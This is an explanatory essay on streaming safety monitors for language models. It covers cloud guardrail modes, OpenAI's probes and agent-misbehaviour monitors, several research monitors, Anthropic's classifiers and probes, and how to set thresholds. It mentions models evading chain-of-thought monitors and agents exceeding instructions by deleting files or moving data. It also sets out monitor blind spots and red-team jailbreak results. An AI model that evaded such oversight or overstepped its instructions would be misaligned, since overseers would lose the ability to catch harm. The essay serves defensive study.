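### What two cloud filters guarantee

Many companies rent both the model and the monitor from a cloud provider, where a setting controls when the check happens. Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers models through its Bedrock service, with a filter called Guardrails. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes two modes. In the default, synchronous mode, Guardrails collects one or more chunks of the response and checks them before the user receives them. In asynchronous mode, it sends chunks as soon as they are available and checks them in the background.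 Once it finds inappropriate content, it blocks the chunks that follow.

AWS credits the synchronous mode with "better accuracy", which is slightly misleading. Guardrails applies the configured policies in both modes, and the difference AWS describes is whether the user sees the text before Guardrails scans it. The asynchronous mode also can't mask sensitive information. Replacing something like a phone number with a placeholder is pointless after the user has read it, so a developer who relies on masking has to accept the synchronous mode's delay.

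Agents built on Bedrock apply the filter every 50 characters by default, according to AWS's *StreamingConfigurations* (2026). That is about 14 tokens, or eight or nine words. At the speeds in the worked example, this interval would delay the first text by just under 0.4 seconds. A 2,000-character answer would need 40 checks.

Kong sells software that sits between a company's applications and the models they use. Developers who connect it to Guardrails can set the chunk size in tokens. Kong's *AI AWS Guardrails Policy* uses 50 tokens as its example, about three and a half times as much text as 50 characters. The setting for which side of the conversation to check is more important. By default, the software checks only the input, so a company that doesn't change this setting has no live check on the model's answers.

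Microsoft offers a similar choice on its Azure cloud. In the default mode, the developer's application receives text in chunks after they pass the filter. With the Asynchronous Filter, it receives text as the model produces it. Microsoft's *Content streaming* recommends the default for applications that need the strictest safety or can't remove text after displaying it, such as customer-facing chatbots in regulated industries, and the Asynchronous Filter when low latency is critical. According to Microsoft, the Asynchronous Filter's signal arrives within roughly 1,000 characters of the offending text. That is about 285 tokens, which is more than four times the exposure in the worked example and enough for a short set of instructions.

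Developers may not treat this as a decision about safety. The documentation for AI SDK, a toolkit for building AI applications, has a troubleshooting page for people who find that text from Azure arrives slowly and in big chunks, which is the visible effect of hold-back. *Azure OpenAI Slow to Stream* passes on a fix that some users have reported, which is to switch the filter from "Default" to "Asynchronous Filter". Developers who do this to cure jerky text also lose the guarantee that the filter checks text before users see it. The page also offers a function that smooths the stream. Smoothing is the better remedy if the complaint is only about big chunks, because the application can release checked text a few words at a time.

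### Pausing to check: GPT-5.6 and its successors

OpenAI introduced the pause-and-check arrangement with GPT-5.6 in July 2026, for Sol and Terra, the two more capable of the family's three models. Probes, which OpenAI calls activation classifiers, look for signs that the model may be about to produce harmful content. If they find any, the system pauses the stream while a separate check decides whether the content is harmful. The system then blocks the answer or resumes the stream. OpenAI trains the probes separately for each model and reserves the arrangement for what it calls higher-risk uses.

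A two-tier monitor also scans conversations with all three models. The first tier is a fast classifier that checks only whether the content concerns biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. If it does, the content goes to a "safety reasoner", a language model trained to work out where an answer falls in OpenAI's list of threats. The reasoner blocks answers in the high-risk categories. It also receives conversations flagged by the pause-and-check system.

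A false alarm by the lightweight first-stage probe does much less harm when it only pauses the answer, because the user loses a moment instead of the answer. Suppose the probe fires on 3% of harmless answers and the second check takes one second. Over a thousand harmless answers, users wait 30 seconds in total, compared with 825 seconds under chunked hold-back. The provider can therefore let the probe fire more often. Cunningham and colleagues used the same reasoning in a two-stage system that was about as robust as their earlier monitor and reduced the extra computing by a factor of 5.4.

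The weakness is that the user sees everything until the probe fires. If it fires ten tokens into a harmful passage, the user has already seen those ten tokens, and any passage it misses is shown in full. A provider could reduce the leak by always displaying text 20 tokens behind the model, which adds a delay of a quarter of a second at 80 tokens a second. The user would then see none of a harmful passage that the probe catches within its first 20 tokens.

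OpenAI tested its two-tier monitor on a deliberately difficult set of examples and measured recall, the share of harmful examples that a monitor catches:

| | Prompt | Generated answer | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 87.7% | 89.7% | 94.8% |
| Cybersecurity | 74.9% | 79.8% | 80.6% |

If the overall figure counts examples that either check caught, checking both the prompt and the answer in biology catches about five percentage points more than checking the answer alone. In cybersecurity it adds less than one point, so the two checks seem to miss mostly the same cases. Checking the prompt is still worthwhile because it comes earlier, but designers shouldn't assume the two checks are independent.

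The monitor misses 19.4% of harmful cybersecurity examples. OpenAI argues that it can still stop a serious cyberattack, because such an attack takes dozens to hundreds of turns and an attacker who needs a new trick for each turn will soon get stuck. If each turn independently had a 19.4% chance of evading the monitor, five in a row would evade it about three times in 10,000. The argument fails if one trick works on every turn, which is why OpenAI concentrated on universal jailbreaks.

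OpenAI's automated search spent over 700,000 GPU-hours looking for jailbreaks. OpenAI tried the best one on CyberGym, a set of hacking tasks, and GPT-5.6 Sol completed 83.0% of them when the safeguards weren't blocking anything. Blocking reduced this to 10.0%, and further fixes reduced it to zero for that one attack. The UK's AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round of its testing, often within hours, and some of them let the model complete long tasks. Unlike ordinary attackers, the testers could see the safety reasoner's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before deciding), the exact wording of the policy and the classifiers' verdicts. OpenAI worked to fix the attacks they reported, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

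I think this is fairly good evidence that the system can block a known attack, but poor evidence that it can withstand a new one from a skilled and well-informed team.

### When the model acts as well as writes

OpenAI kept both systems for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and added a monitor for the model's own misbehaviour. It checks whether an agent goes beyond its instructions, for example by moving sensitive data without permission or deleting files the user wanted to keep. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the monitor reads the conversation and the agent's actions and chain of thought. It runs in parallel with the agent's work and can pause or end the conversation when it detects a severe problem.

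Parallel checking is riskier for agents than for prose. A user who receives 66 tokens of a bad answer might ignore them, but an agent can delete a database with a ten-token command. OpenAI acknowledges that harmful actions can occur before the monitor intervenes.

The provider can instead hold back each command until the monitor has checked it. If an agent issues 300 commands in an hour and each check takes 0.2 seconds, the checks add one minute. A more careful monitor that takes five seconds per check would add 25 minutes, which few users would accept. A sensible compromise is to hold back only irreversible commands, such as deletions, payments and messages to other people, and to check the rest in parallel. OpenAI already has a check, called auto-review, that can refuse individual actions. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes tests of how the model reacts to these refusals.

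A parallel monitor can also stop only what it can track. Some developers send OpenAI each request separately, with no link to the previous one. OpenAI still monitors these requests and can alert the developer, but it can't join them into one task or pause that task automatically. It doesn't use the new monitor in Chat Completions, an older interface, because the model can't reason and use tools at the same time there. A company that buys an agent should therefore ask which interface the agent uses, as well as whether the provider monitors the model.

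The monitor's usefulness also depends partly on whether the chain of thought reveals what the model is doing. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, was better in some tests than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors that read the chain of thought. He expects that such monitoring will soon have little value in the cases that matter most. He may be too pessimistic, since he accepts that monitors that see both the reasoning and the actions can still catch some sabotage. But if the reasoning becomes less informative, the monitor will have to rely more on the actions, and an action may cause harm before a parallel monitor reads it.

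### Answers that vanish

Some chatbots that check in parallel also delete text from the screen when the monitor fires. In February 2023, New York Times columnist Kevin Roose pressed Microsoft's Bing chatbot (later renamed Copilot) to describe its darkest wishes. It wrote about engineering a deadly virus and stealing nuclear access codes. A generic error message then replaced the text, but Roose had already read it, and he described it in the newspaper.

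DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, ran into the same problem in January 2025, when its chatbot became popular abroad. Users asked about subjects that the Chinese government censors, such as the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square. In some cases they watched the chatbot begin a substantial answer, then saw it replaced by a message that the question was beyond its scope. People recorded their screens and shared the results. If the aim was to keep users from reading the answers, hold-back would have worked better, because the deletions showed users what the company didn't want them to see.

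Deleting text keeps an abusive message out of the saved conversation, and it may spare a user who hasn't read that far. But it is a poor remedy for a dangerous mistake, such as a wrong dose of medicine, and a visible correction would be safer, because the user may remember the dose and never learn that it was wrong.

Deletion also works only if the application removes the text when the signal arrives. By then, a developer's program that receives the stream may already have saved the text, emailed it or run it as code. Microsoft's advice about the Asynchronous Filter therefore depends partly on whether the application can remove text afterwards.

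### Speech

A voice assistant can't delete a word the user has heard, but speech is slow. At 150 words a minute, speech runs at about four tokens a second, so a model that writes 80 tokens a second can be about 20 times faster. If the software produces the transcript first, the monitor can usually read a sentence well before the user hears it.

OpenAI's software for building voice agents makes use of the fact that a model writes text faster than it is spoken. According to the company's 2025 documentation, the guardrails run on the transcript about every 100 characters by default and interrupt the agent if they fire. At the speeds in the worked example, the model writes 100 characters in about 0.36 seconds and the check takes another 0.2 seconds, while saying those characters takes six or seven seconds. So if harmful speech starts with the first word, the user hears one or two words of it,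 and if it starts later, the user probably hears none.

A provider could remove that small exposure by holding back the first half-second of sound. But people in conversation usually answer one another within a fraction of a second, so an extra half-second of silence on top of the model's response time is noticeable. The assistant could fill the gap with a harmless phrase such as "Let me see", as long as it doesn't do so every time.

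A transcript also leaves out how the words sound. While testing GPT-4o in 2024, OpenAI found that the model occasionally imitated the user's voice. No check on the words could have caught this, so the company ran a classifier on the audio as the model generated it and blocked the output if the voice didn't match the one the user had chosen.

The lead that a transcript gives the monitor is useful only if the application can stop the sound. Voice software often sends audio to the user's device ahead of playback to avoid gaps. The application has to discard this audio when the monitor fires. Otherwise, a phone that has already received ten seconds of speech will play all of it, however quickly the monitor fired.

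## Building a monitor that can judge an unfinished answer

The monitor has to judge unfinished text wherever the provider places the check. Li and colleagues got poor results with the easiest approach, which is to rerun a classifier trained on complete answers each time the answer grows.

Researchers trained a classifier based on Qwen2.5, an open-weight language model with 7 billion parameters, to tell harmful answers from harmless ones. Given complete answers, it caught 92.3% of the harmful ones and wrongly flagged 6.7% of the harmless ones. When the researchers instead ran it on the partial answer after every token, it caught 98.4% of the harmful answers but also stopped 36.8% of the harmless ones.

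### Why beginnings mislead a classifier

Monitoring unfinished answers causes more false alarms partly because the classifier makes more judgments. It judges a complete answer once, but it judges a growing 800-token answer up to 800 times, and the provider can't take back an early stop. If each judgment had an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm, the monitor would stop 55% of harmless answers of that length. The real figure would be much lower because each judgment covers nearly the same text as the one before, but the extra judgments can only add false alarms.

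The training labels cause a deeper problem if the developer copies each answer's label to all its beginnings. Suppose two answers open with "Many household products contain strong chemicals", but one goes on to explain safe storage and the other how to poison someone. The classifier is then trained on the same sentence labeled once as harmless and once as harmful.

Training usually penalises a classifier by its cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct label. If a share q of the answers with this opening turn out harmful, the average penalty for predicting p is

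−q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p)

and it is smallest at p = q. In this example q is one half, so the classifier learns to score a harmless sentence at 0.5. Cunningham and colleagues use the same kind of example to explain why whole-answer labels mislead a streaming classifier. The score isn't even a good forecast, because developers typically train on a large share of harmful answers, while in real traffic almost everyone who writes that sentence goes on to something harmless.

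The figures from Li and colleagues also suggest that their classifier was reacting to the subject of the conversation. Nearly all their harmful answers followed harmful prompts, but so did 6,091 of the 16,245 harmless answers, many of them presumably refusals. A rule that ignored the answer and flagged every harmful prompt would catch 98.8% of the harmful answers and stop 37.5% of the harmless ones. The classifier's results were almost the same when it judged only the beginnings of answers. This could be a coincidence, but a refusal that starts "I can't help you poison" does look alarming when the classifier has only those words to judge.

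### Labelling the harmful words

Li and colleagues' remedy is to show the classifier which words are harmful. They first tried asking a capable language model to pick out these words. They also tried comparing how likely each word was under the censored and uncensored versions of one model. They read through the results and found that neither method had produced sensible labels.

The researchers settled on a cruder rule. A language model labelled each sentence as harmful or harmless, and a program then marked the nouns, verbs and adjectives in the harmful sentences, skipping words such as "of" and "the". They discarded any answer whose sentence labels contradicted its overall label. The resulting dataset, FineHarm, contains about 29,000 prompt-answer pairs. The rule marked only a third of the words in the harmful answers.

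They used this dataset to train the Streaming Content Monitor, or SCM, which scores every token as it arrives. During training, a second scorer judges the complete answer, and the developer removes it afterwards. Training reduces a total penalty, or loss, with three parts:

L = α·L_tok + (1 − α)·L_hol + β·L_logic

L_tok measures mistakes about tokens and L_hol measures mistakes about complete answers, while α and β set how much each part counts. L_logic penalises contradictions between the two scorers, since a harmful answer must contain at least one harmful token. If c_hol is the score of the complete answer and c_tok is the highest token score, then

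L_logic = −log(1 − c_hol + c_hol·c_tok)

This is large when the complete answer looks harmful but none of its tokens do. The token scorer therefore learns something about how answers tend to end, although it never has access to the ending when it is in use.

The 7-billion-parameter SCM caught 97.2% of harmful answers and stopped 2.3% of harmless ones. On average, it stopped a harmful answer after reading 18% of the text. It stopped about half of them within the first 10% of the text and over 80% within the first 30%. The setting k is the number of harmful tokens needed for a stop. Raising k from one to ten raised precision (the share of flagged answers that were harmful) from about 84% to 98%, but reduced recall (the share of harmful answers that were flagged) from about 99% to 91%.

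The 18% figure is impressive, but it probably makes SCM look better than it would on harder answers. In FineHarm, the answer to a harmful prompt is usually either a refusal or an attempt to help, and the first few words tend to reveal which. Answers that start responsibly and then turn harmful are harder to catch. Li and colleagues give one example, in which the model condemns poaching, writes "However" and then offers a guide to it. SCM detected the change, but we can't tell from one example how often it would. Even at 18%, the user would already have received 144 tokens of an 800-token answer if the provider checks in parallel.

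### Finding the first unsafe point

Qwen3Guard-Stream, from Alibaba's Qwen team, learns where an answer first becomes unsafe. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes how the team found that point without asking people to mark it.

The team cut each harmful answer off at every token and had several language models continue it in different ways. A version of Qwen3Guard that reads complete answers then judged the results. A token became a candidate if at least 85% of its continuations were judged unsafe or "controversial", a label for content that some policies allow and others don't. The team chose 85% because it agreed well with human judgments in early tests.

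This test alone would put the boundary too early, because some models write harmful continuations of innocent openings. A larger language model therefore read only the text up to the candidate token, with instructions not to guess what came next, and decided whether that text was already unsafe. The first token to fail both tests became the boundary. The team labelled everything before it safe and gave everything from it onwards the answer's original label.

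The finished monitor adds two small classifiers to a Qwen3 language model. One classifies the prompt, and the other classifies each token of the answer. The monitor flags an answer only when it classifies two tokens in a row as unsafe or controversial, whereas the k tokens that SCM requires can be anywhere in the answer.

The team compared the streaming and complete-answer versions using F1, which combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R) and runs from 0 to 100. On seven English tests of answers, the largest streaming version averaged 81.1 and its complete-answer counterpart 83.9. The team puts the loss across all the tests at around two points, which is modest given that the streaming version makes it possible to stop an answer halfway. On one of the English tests, though, the gap was six points.

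### Forecasting where the answer is heading

A monitor trained to find the first unsafe point waits until the text is already unsafe. Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026), in *Predict, Don't React*, trained theirs, StreamGuard, to estimate how likely an answer is to become harmful. They also start by cutting answers off and having other models continue them, but they keep the average score as the label. If x is the prompt, y the text so far and ỹ₁ to ỹ_M the sampled continuations, the label is

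v = (1/M) Σ O(x, y + ỹₘ)

where O is a judge that scores each completed answer from 0 to 1. The researchers used 16 continuations, four from each of four models. If twelve of the 16 turn out fully harmful and the rest harmless, the label is 0.75. An opening such as "The" gets a low label even when the original answer ended badly, because most ways of continuing it are harmless.

The table below applies each method to an invented answer about email fraud. The forecasts are illustrative values at the end of each sentence.

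| Sentence | Copied whole-answer label | Words SCM learns are harmful | Qwen3Guard-Stream label | StreamGuard forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most banks contact customers by email. | harmful | none | safe | 0.1 |
| Older customers tend to trust these messages. | harmful | none | safe | 0.6 |
| Pretend to be the bank and ask for their password. | harmful | pretend, bank, ask, password | unsafe by the end | 1.0 |
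| Always write politely. | harmful | none | unsafe | 1.0 |

With a threshold of 0.5, StreamGuard would stop this answer after the second sentence, before the user had read anything harmful. But it would also stop a fraud-prevention leaflet that opened the same way, if the sampled continuations were as harmful.

Kavumba and colleagues tested StreamGuard on 813 unsafe answers that the Qwen team had published. Annotators had marked the sentence in each answer where the harm begins, and Kavumba and colleagues counted a stop as on time if it came by the end of that sentence.

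| Monitor (8 billion parameters) | On time | Late | Missed | False alarms on difficult harmless answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StreamGuard | 92.6% | 2.5% | 4.9% | 4.5% |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream, strict mode | 89.9% | 2.2% | 7.9% | 4.6% |

StreamGuard missed fewer harmful answers without raising more false alarms, which is progress, but the timing figures are weaker evidence than they look. In 91% of the answers, the marked sentence was the first one, so the test contains few answers that turn harmful later, where a forecast should be most useful. The scoring also doesn't penalize stopping too early, so a monitor that always fired on the first token would count as on time in every case. The false alarms in the last column rule out such a monitor. They come from a separate test of harmless answers that share a lot of vocabulary with dangerous ones.

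The forecasts also depend on which model generates the continuations. StreamGuard stopped 93.8% of the harmful answers on time when a single small Llama model generated them all, and 85.9% when a small Qwen model did. A provider whose own model usually turns a risky opening into a warning could sample continuations from that model. Otherwise, it will train the monitor to predict other models' harmful continuations.

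Sampling takes a lot of computation, but the provider has to do it only once. Sampling 16 continuations at every token of a 400-token answer produces 6,400 continuations. Labelling roughly every eighth token reduces this to about 800, and it made little difference to the results in the researchers' tests. In use, the monitors that Kavumba and colleagues timed took between 2.4 and 9.5 milliseconds per decision, so they could keep up with a model that writes 80 tokens a second, or one every 12.5 milliseconds.

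### Do these monitors fire for the right reason?

In *NExT-Guard*, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared when monitors fire with when harm appears. Annotators marked the unsafe tokens in 300 answers, chosen because the unsafe parts were easy to locate. Both SCM and Qwen3Guard-Stream tended to fire before the first unsafe token. The researchers attribute this to overfitting, meaning that the monitors had learned to react to isolated alarming words regardless of context.

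If Fang and colleagues are right, SCM is fast partly because it flags answers too readily. But they were promoting a rival monitor, and flagging a harmful answer early can also be a sign of good forecasting. A better test, which SCM was not given, is how often a monitor flags harmless answers full of alarming words. Qwen3Guard-Stream wrongly flagged 4.6% of such answers. That rate would be far too high for ordinary traffic, but a monitor that only reacted to keywords would presumably have done much worse.

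The rival monitor, NExT-Guard, needs no token labels. It starts from a classifier for complete answers, on the theory that the classifier's result must build up token by token. To expose these intermediate signals, a sparse autoencoder separates the classifier's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. The researchers picked about 32 features that were much more active in unsafe answers than in safe ones. At each token, the monitor computes a weighted sum of their activity, with more weight on the features that best separated the two groups, and stops the answer when the sum passes a threshold.

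NExT-Guard averaged an F1 of 84.3 on three tests of answers, compared with 77.0 for the best of the other streaming monitors. That lead comes from one test, on which NExT-Guard scored 88.8 and the other monitor 63.7. On the remaining two, NExT-Guard averaged slightly less. A provider could adapt it to a new kind of harm without relabelling thousands of answers, which makes it attractive, but these results don't show that it is more accurate in general.

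### Anthropic's first system

Anthropic had the narrower task of stopping detailed help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but its monitor had to withstand people trying hard to get past it. Its 2025 system used one classifier for the prompt and another for the answer. To train them, Sharma and colleagues wrote a "constitution", a list in ordinary language of what the system should allow and block. For example, the list allows explanations of high-school chemistry but not help with acquiring restricted chemicals.

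A language model without safety training then wrote questions and answers for each category. The team had other programs translate and reword them, added known types of jailbreaks, and mixed in a large pool of harmless text to reduce false alarms. When a new danger appears, the company can change the constitution and generate new training data, which is much quicker than collecting real examples.

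Surprisingly, the answer classifier's training used the copied labels that cause so much trouble elsewhere. For an answer of T tokens with overall label y, the loss was

L = λ·L_next + Σ BCE(y, pₜ), summed over t = 1, …, T

BCE is the cross-entropy penalty from the example about household chemicals, and pₜ is the classifier's estimate after t tokens. L_next, weighted by λ, is the ordinary penalty for failing to predict the next token. It keeps the classifier from losing its general language ability.

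Sharma and colleagues got better results when they replaced pₜ with the highest score so far. This matches how the monitor works in practice, since one high score ends the answer for good. But training on only the highest score gives the classifier very little to learn from, because only one token in each answer receives the correction. One solution is to start with the ordinary scores and shift gradually to the highest one during training.

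Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype, a process called red-teaming, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. In an estimated 3,000 hours or more, nobody got it to answer all ten test questions in even half the detail of an unguarded model. One reported jailbreak seemed to work, but only because a software error let participants receive up to 128 more tokens, or about 450 characters, after the classifier had correctly flagged the text as harmful. Anthropic later acknowledged that its bounty programme had turned up one genuine universal jailbreak.

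The prototype refused too many harmless requests to be suitable for everyday use. A more practical version blocked over 95% of a set of jailbreak attempts that it hadn't seen in training, compared with 14% for the model alone. This version added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

### Reading the answer with its prompt

Each classifier saw only one side of the conversation, and further testing showed that some attacks produced prompts and answers that looked harmful only when read together. Cunningham and colleagues therefore replaced the two classifiers with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer along with the prompt. They didn't need a new training method, because the existing prompt classifier worked well when they gave it both sides.

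Red-teamers found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts on the older design and two in 226,000 attempts on the exchange classifier, or about half as many per attempt. An attack counted as high-risk if it got answers to more than five of eight test questions, with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. But the exchange classifier cost 50% more to run, because a larger model had to read every answer.

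The team then built the two-stage system. The first classifier was about a third the size of the second and sent the traffic it flagged, roughly 10% of the total, to the second instead of blocking it. The team set the first classifier's threshold low enough to catch the vast majority of known attacks. The two-stage design accounted for only part of the reduction in compute, because a newer, more efficient second-stage classifier alone cut compute to a third.

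The small classifier still accounted for about 77% of the remaining compute because it had to read every exchange, even though it used little compute on each one. To save much more, the team needed a first stage that used almost no compute.

### Training a probe to wait for evidence

A probe meets that requirement. For a medium-sized open model, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while even a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion. But such a simple calculation produces erratic scores, and the probe's training labels still describe whole exchanges.

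They dealt with the erratic scores by averaging. Let zₜ = W·ψₜ + b be the probe's raw score at token t, before the function σ turns it into a value between 0 and 1. The smoothed score is the average of the latest M raw scores:

z̄ₜ = (1/M)(zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋ₘ₊₁), with m = M

The team used M = 16. Suppose instead that M = 4, the threshold is 0.5, and two answers each begin with three tokens that score −4. One is a history essay with a single alarming word, and the other turns harmful at the fourth token.

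| Token | Essay: raw score | Smoothed | σ(smoothed) | Harmful answer: raw score | Smoothed | σ(smoothed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | −1.5 | 0.18 | 3 | −2.25 | 0.10 |
| 5 | −4 | −1.5 | 0.18 | 3 | −0.5 | 0.38 |
| 6 | −4 | −1.5 | 0.18 | 3 | 1.25 | 0.78 |
| 7 | −4 | −1.5 | 0.18 | 3 | 3 | 0.95 |

Smoothing keeps the essay's score well below the threshold, even though the alarming word would score σ(6), or 0.998, on its own and set off the monitor. The harmful answer crosses the threshold at the sixth token, two tokens later than it would without smoothing. With M = 16 and the same raw scores, the delay would be nine tokens, or about a tenth of a second at 80 tokens a second. Longer averages made the probe worse at catching attacks.

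In live use, the software keeps a running average instead. It blends each new score into a single number, so it doesn't have to store the last 16 scores.

To deal with the labels, the team changed how much each token counts in training. For an exchange of T tokens with label y, the loss is

L = Σ wₜ · BCE(y, σ(z̄ₜ)), summed over t = M, …, T

and the weights are

wₜ = exp(z̄ₜ/τ) / Σ exp(z̄ₛ/τ), with the lower sum over s = M, …, T

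A mistake counts more at tokens where the probe's score is high. The setting τ controls how strongly high scores dominate. The team used τ = 1, so a token with a smoothed score of 3 counts e⁷, or about 1,100, times as much as one with a score of −4.

In the harmful answer that opens with an innocent sentence about household products, the probe can score the opening at −4 with almost no penalty, provided that it scores the dangerous part highly. If it gives every token a low score, the weights are roughly equal and the penalty is large throughout, so it can't avoid the penalty by never raising an alarm. In a harmless answer, one confident false alarm receives nearly all the weight and a heavy penalty, which is appropriate because one false alarm is enough to end the answer.

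Smoothing and weighting each made the probe harder to get past, and using both worked best. Reading activations from every layer of the model (every stage of its calculation) instead of a few also made it harder to get past. On about 7,000 exchanges from red-teaming, the resulting probe did nearly as well as a separate classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. But it flagged more harmless scientific requests, which is a good reason not to let a probe block answers on its own.

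The probe and the separate classifier also tended to make different mistakes. Combining their scores worked better than combining two classifiers, even though the two classifiers used more computing. Anthropic argues that an attacker will find it harder to manipulate a model's internal state than its text. That seems plausible, but the test shows only that the probe and the classifier complement each other on attacks people had already tried.

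### The production system and its cost

The system that Anthropic built for Claude Sonnet 4.5 uses the probe to watch every exchange. When the probe's score passes a threshold, a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange too, and the system combines the two raw scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

If the probe gives 2 and the classifier gives −3, the final score is 1.1 − 1.35 = −0.25. σ(−0.25) is 0.44, so with a threshold of 0.5 the answer continues. The probe's positive score indicated a possible problem, but it was outweighed by the negative score from the classifier, which can use more of the context.

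Anthropic tried this on real traffic for a month starting December 1, 2025, in a "shadow deployment", which records a new monitor's verdicts without acting on them. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the system would ultimately have blocked roughly one in 110 of those exchanges.

Cunningham and colleagues compare the four designs as follows, with the cost of the older two-classifier system set at 100:

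| System | Relative cost | High-risk vulnerabilities | Red-team attempts | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 |
| Small classifier, then large | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 |

The figure of 3.5 is a percentage of the older system's cost, not of the cost of running the model. If the older system added 23.7% to the cost of running the model, the new one adds about 0.8%, which is consistent with Anthropic's estimate of roughly 1% for traffic to Claude Opus 4.0.

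In the two-stage system, the large classifier used about 23% of the total compute (6.4 of 27.8) to read a tenth of the traffic. Reading 5.5% of the traffic should therefore take 3.5, which is the new system's entire total. The probe itself adds almost no compute, so the total depends almost entirely on how often it escalates. If users started asking many more borderline questions and the probe escalated 11% of traffic, the total would double.

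The evidence on cost is stronger than the evidence on robustness. At the older system's rate, red-teamers would have found an average of 3.7 vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts, and they would have found one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The new system is probably better than the 2025 one, but counts of two, five and one are too small to rank the three later designs. The systems are also harder to compare because they guarded different models, and the team replaced half of the test questions and changed the rewards along the way.

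In about 1,700 hours, nobody found a jailbreak that got the production system to answer all eight questions in at least half the detail of an unguarded model. Nobody in the bounty programme had found one for the two-stage system either, but experts outside the programme then did, with a lot of effort and automated tools. A provider should therefore be wary of concluding much from an unclaimed bounty.

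Companies that rent a model through an interface usually can't copy this design, because they have no access to the activations. They need a monitor that reads text. StreamGuard has an advantage over other monitors of this kind because its training labels are tied to the text rather than to one model's tokens. Kavumba and colleagues used the labels to train a one-billion-parameter monitor from a different model family, and it missed only 3.5% of the harmful answers in the timing test. A provider with access to the activations must train a new probe for each model it releases, because a probe built for one model doesn't work on another's activations.

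### What OpenAI's 20% covers

In August 2026, OpenAI reported a much higher figure for a different kind of monitoring, roughly 20% of the computing used to run the models being monitored. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, the system looks for misbehaviour by OpenAI's own models during internal work. It covered all use of Astra, which OpenAI had not yet released, as well as training and tests in which models at the level of GPT-5.6 Sol or above could use tools.

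That system reads far more than a chat monitor does, including the models' chains of thought, and has more time to do it. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes and stops the run if staff can't clear the alert by then. The company said it would not pass the cost on to customers, and it didn't disclose what share of its total computing it monitors. So a provider can't use the 20% figure to estimate the cost of adding a live stop to a chatbot, and the figure doesn't show that OpenAI's methods are twenty times as expensive as Anthropic's.

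OpenAI also begins with the check that uses the least compute. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes as the first layer of OpenAI's internal system, followed by a model that reviews what the probes flag and then an agent that investigates. The monitor that watches GPT-6 Astra's tool-using work for customers has a similar design, and OpenAI describes the compute it uses as "significant". An agent that works for hours produces far more text than a chatbot answering a question, so even with probes as the first layer, providers of agents should expect a compute overhead of well over 1%.

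## Setting the threshold and counting the cost of false alarms

Decision theory has a simple rule for setting a monitor's threshold, though the numbers that go into it are hard to come by.

### When a stop is worth making

Let p be the chance that an answer is harmful, H the harm that a stop averts if it is, and C the cost of the stop if the answer is harmless. The monitor should intervene when

p × H > (1 − p) × C

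which is the same as p > C/(C + H).

If a correct stop prevents 10,000 times as much harm as a wrong stop causes, the monitor should stop an answer whenever p, the probability that it is harmful, is above one in 10,001. The monitor will then stop many answers that are more than 99.9% likely to be harmless, just as airport staff open thousands of harmless suitcases to find a dangerous one.

H is the harm that the stop averts, which may be much less than the harm the answer could do. If the user can find the same instructions in a library, or will get them by rewording the question, a stop averts very little. C depends on what the user gets instead. Switching to a weaker model is usually less disruptive for the user than a flat refusal, so a provider that does this can justify a lower threshold. If the switch makes C ten times smaller, the threshold should be about one in 100,000.

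The monitor's score overstates p because of the large share of harmful answers in its training data, but a provider can correct for this with odds:

real odds of harm = odds implied by the score × (odds of harm in real traffic ÷ odds of harm in the training data)

Suppose half the training examples were harmful, but only ten in a million real exchanges are. A score of 0.99 implies odds of 99 to 1 that an answer is harmful, and the correction divides those odds by about 100,000, which leaves roughly 1 to 1,000. The answer is still about 99.9% likely to be harmless. If H is 10,000 times C, the right threshold is a score of about 0.91, so the monitor should stop the answer anyway. The correction assumes that the scores are accurate probabilities for the training data and that real attacks look like the training examples, and neither assumption is quite true.

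A bigger difficulty is that nobody can credibly estimate H for a biological weapon. In 2025, Sharma and colleagues avoided this problem by first setting limits on false alarms. They tried many pairs of thresholds for their prompt and answer classifiers and kept the pair that caught the most jailbreaks within those limits. The classifiers could add at most 0.5 percentage points to the refusal rate on longer conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. They could wrongly stop at most 5% of WildChat's single questions, and add at most five percentage points to the refusal rate on OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts that look harmful.

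People can agree on a limit like this more easily than on how much weight to give a catastrophe, but the limit still implies a weight. Suppose a company could cut its false alarm rate from 0.5% to 0.4% by letting through one more harmful answer per million. If it declines, it is treating that answer as worse than 1,000 wrong stops.

### Five hundred false alarms for every ten true stops

If ten in a million exchanges are harmful, a monitor that catches 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly stops 0.05% of the rest will stop about 500 harmless exchanges while catching nine or ten harmful ones.

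| | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Exchanges | 10 | 999,990 |
| Stopped | 9.5 | 500 |
| Let through | 0.5 | 999,490 |

The monitor makes about 500 false alarms for nine or ten true stops, so 98% of the people it interrupts have done nothing wrong. Only a lower false alarm rate would help much, because even a monitor that caught all ten real cases would be wrong in 98% of its stops. A provider should also be slow to treat one stop as evidence against a user, who on these numbers is almost certainly innocent.

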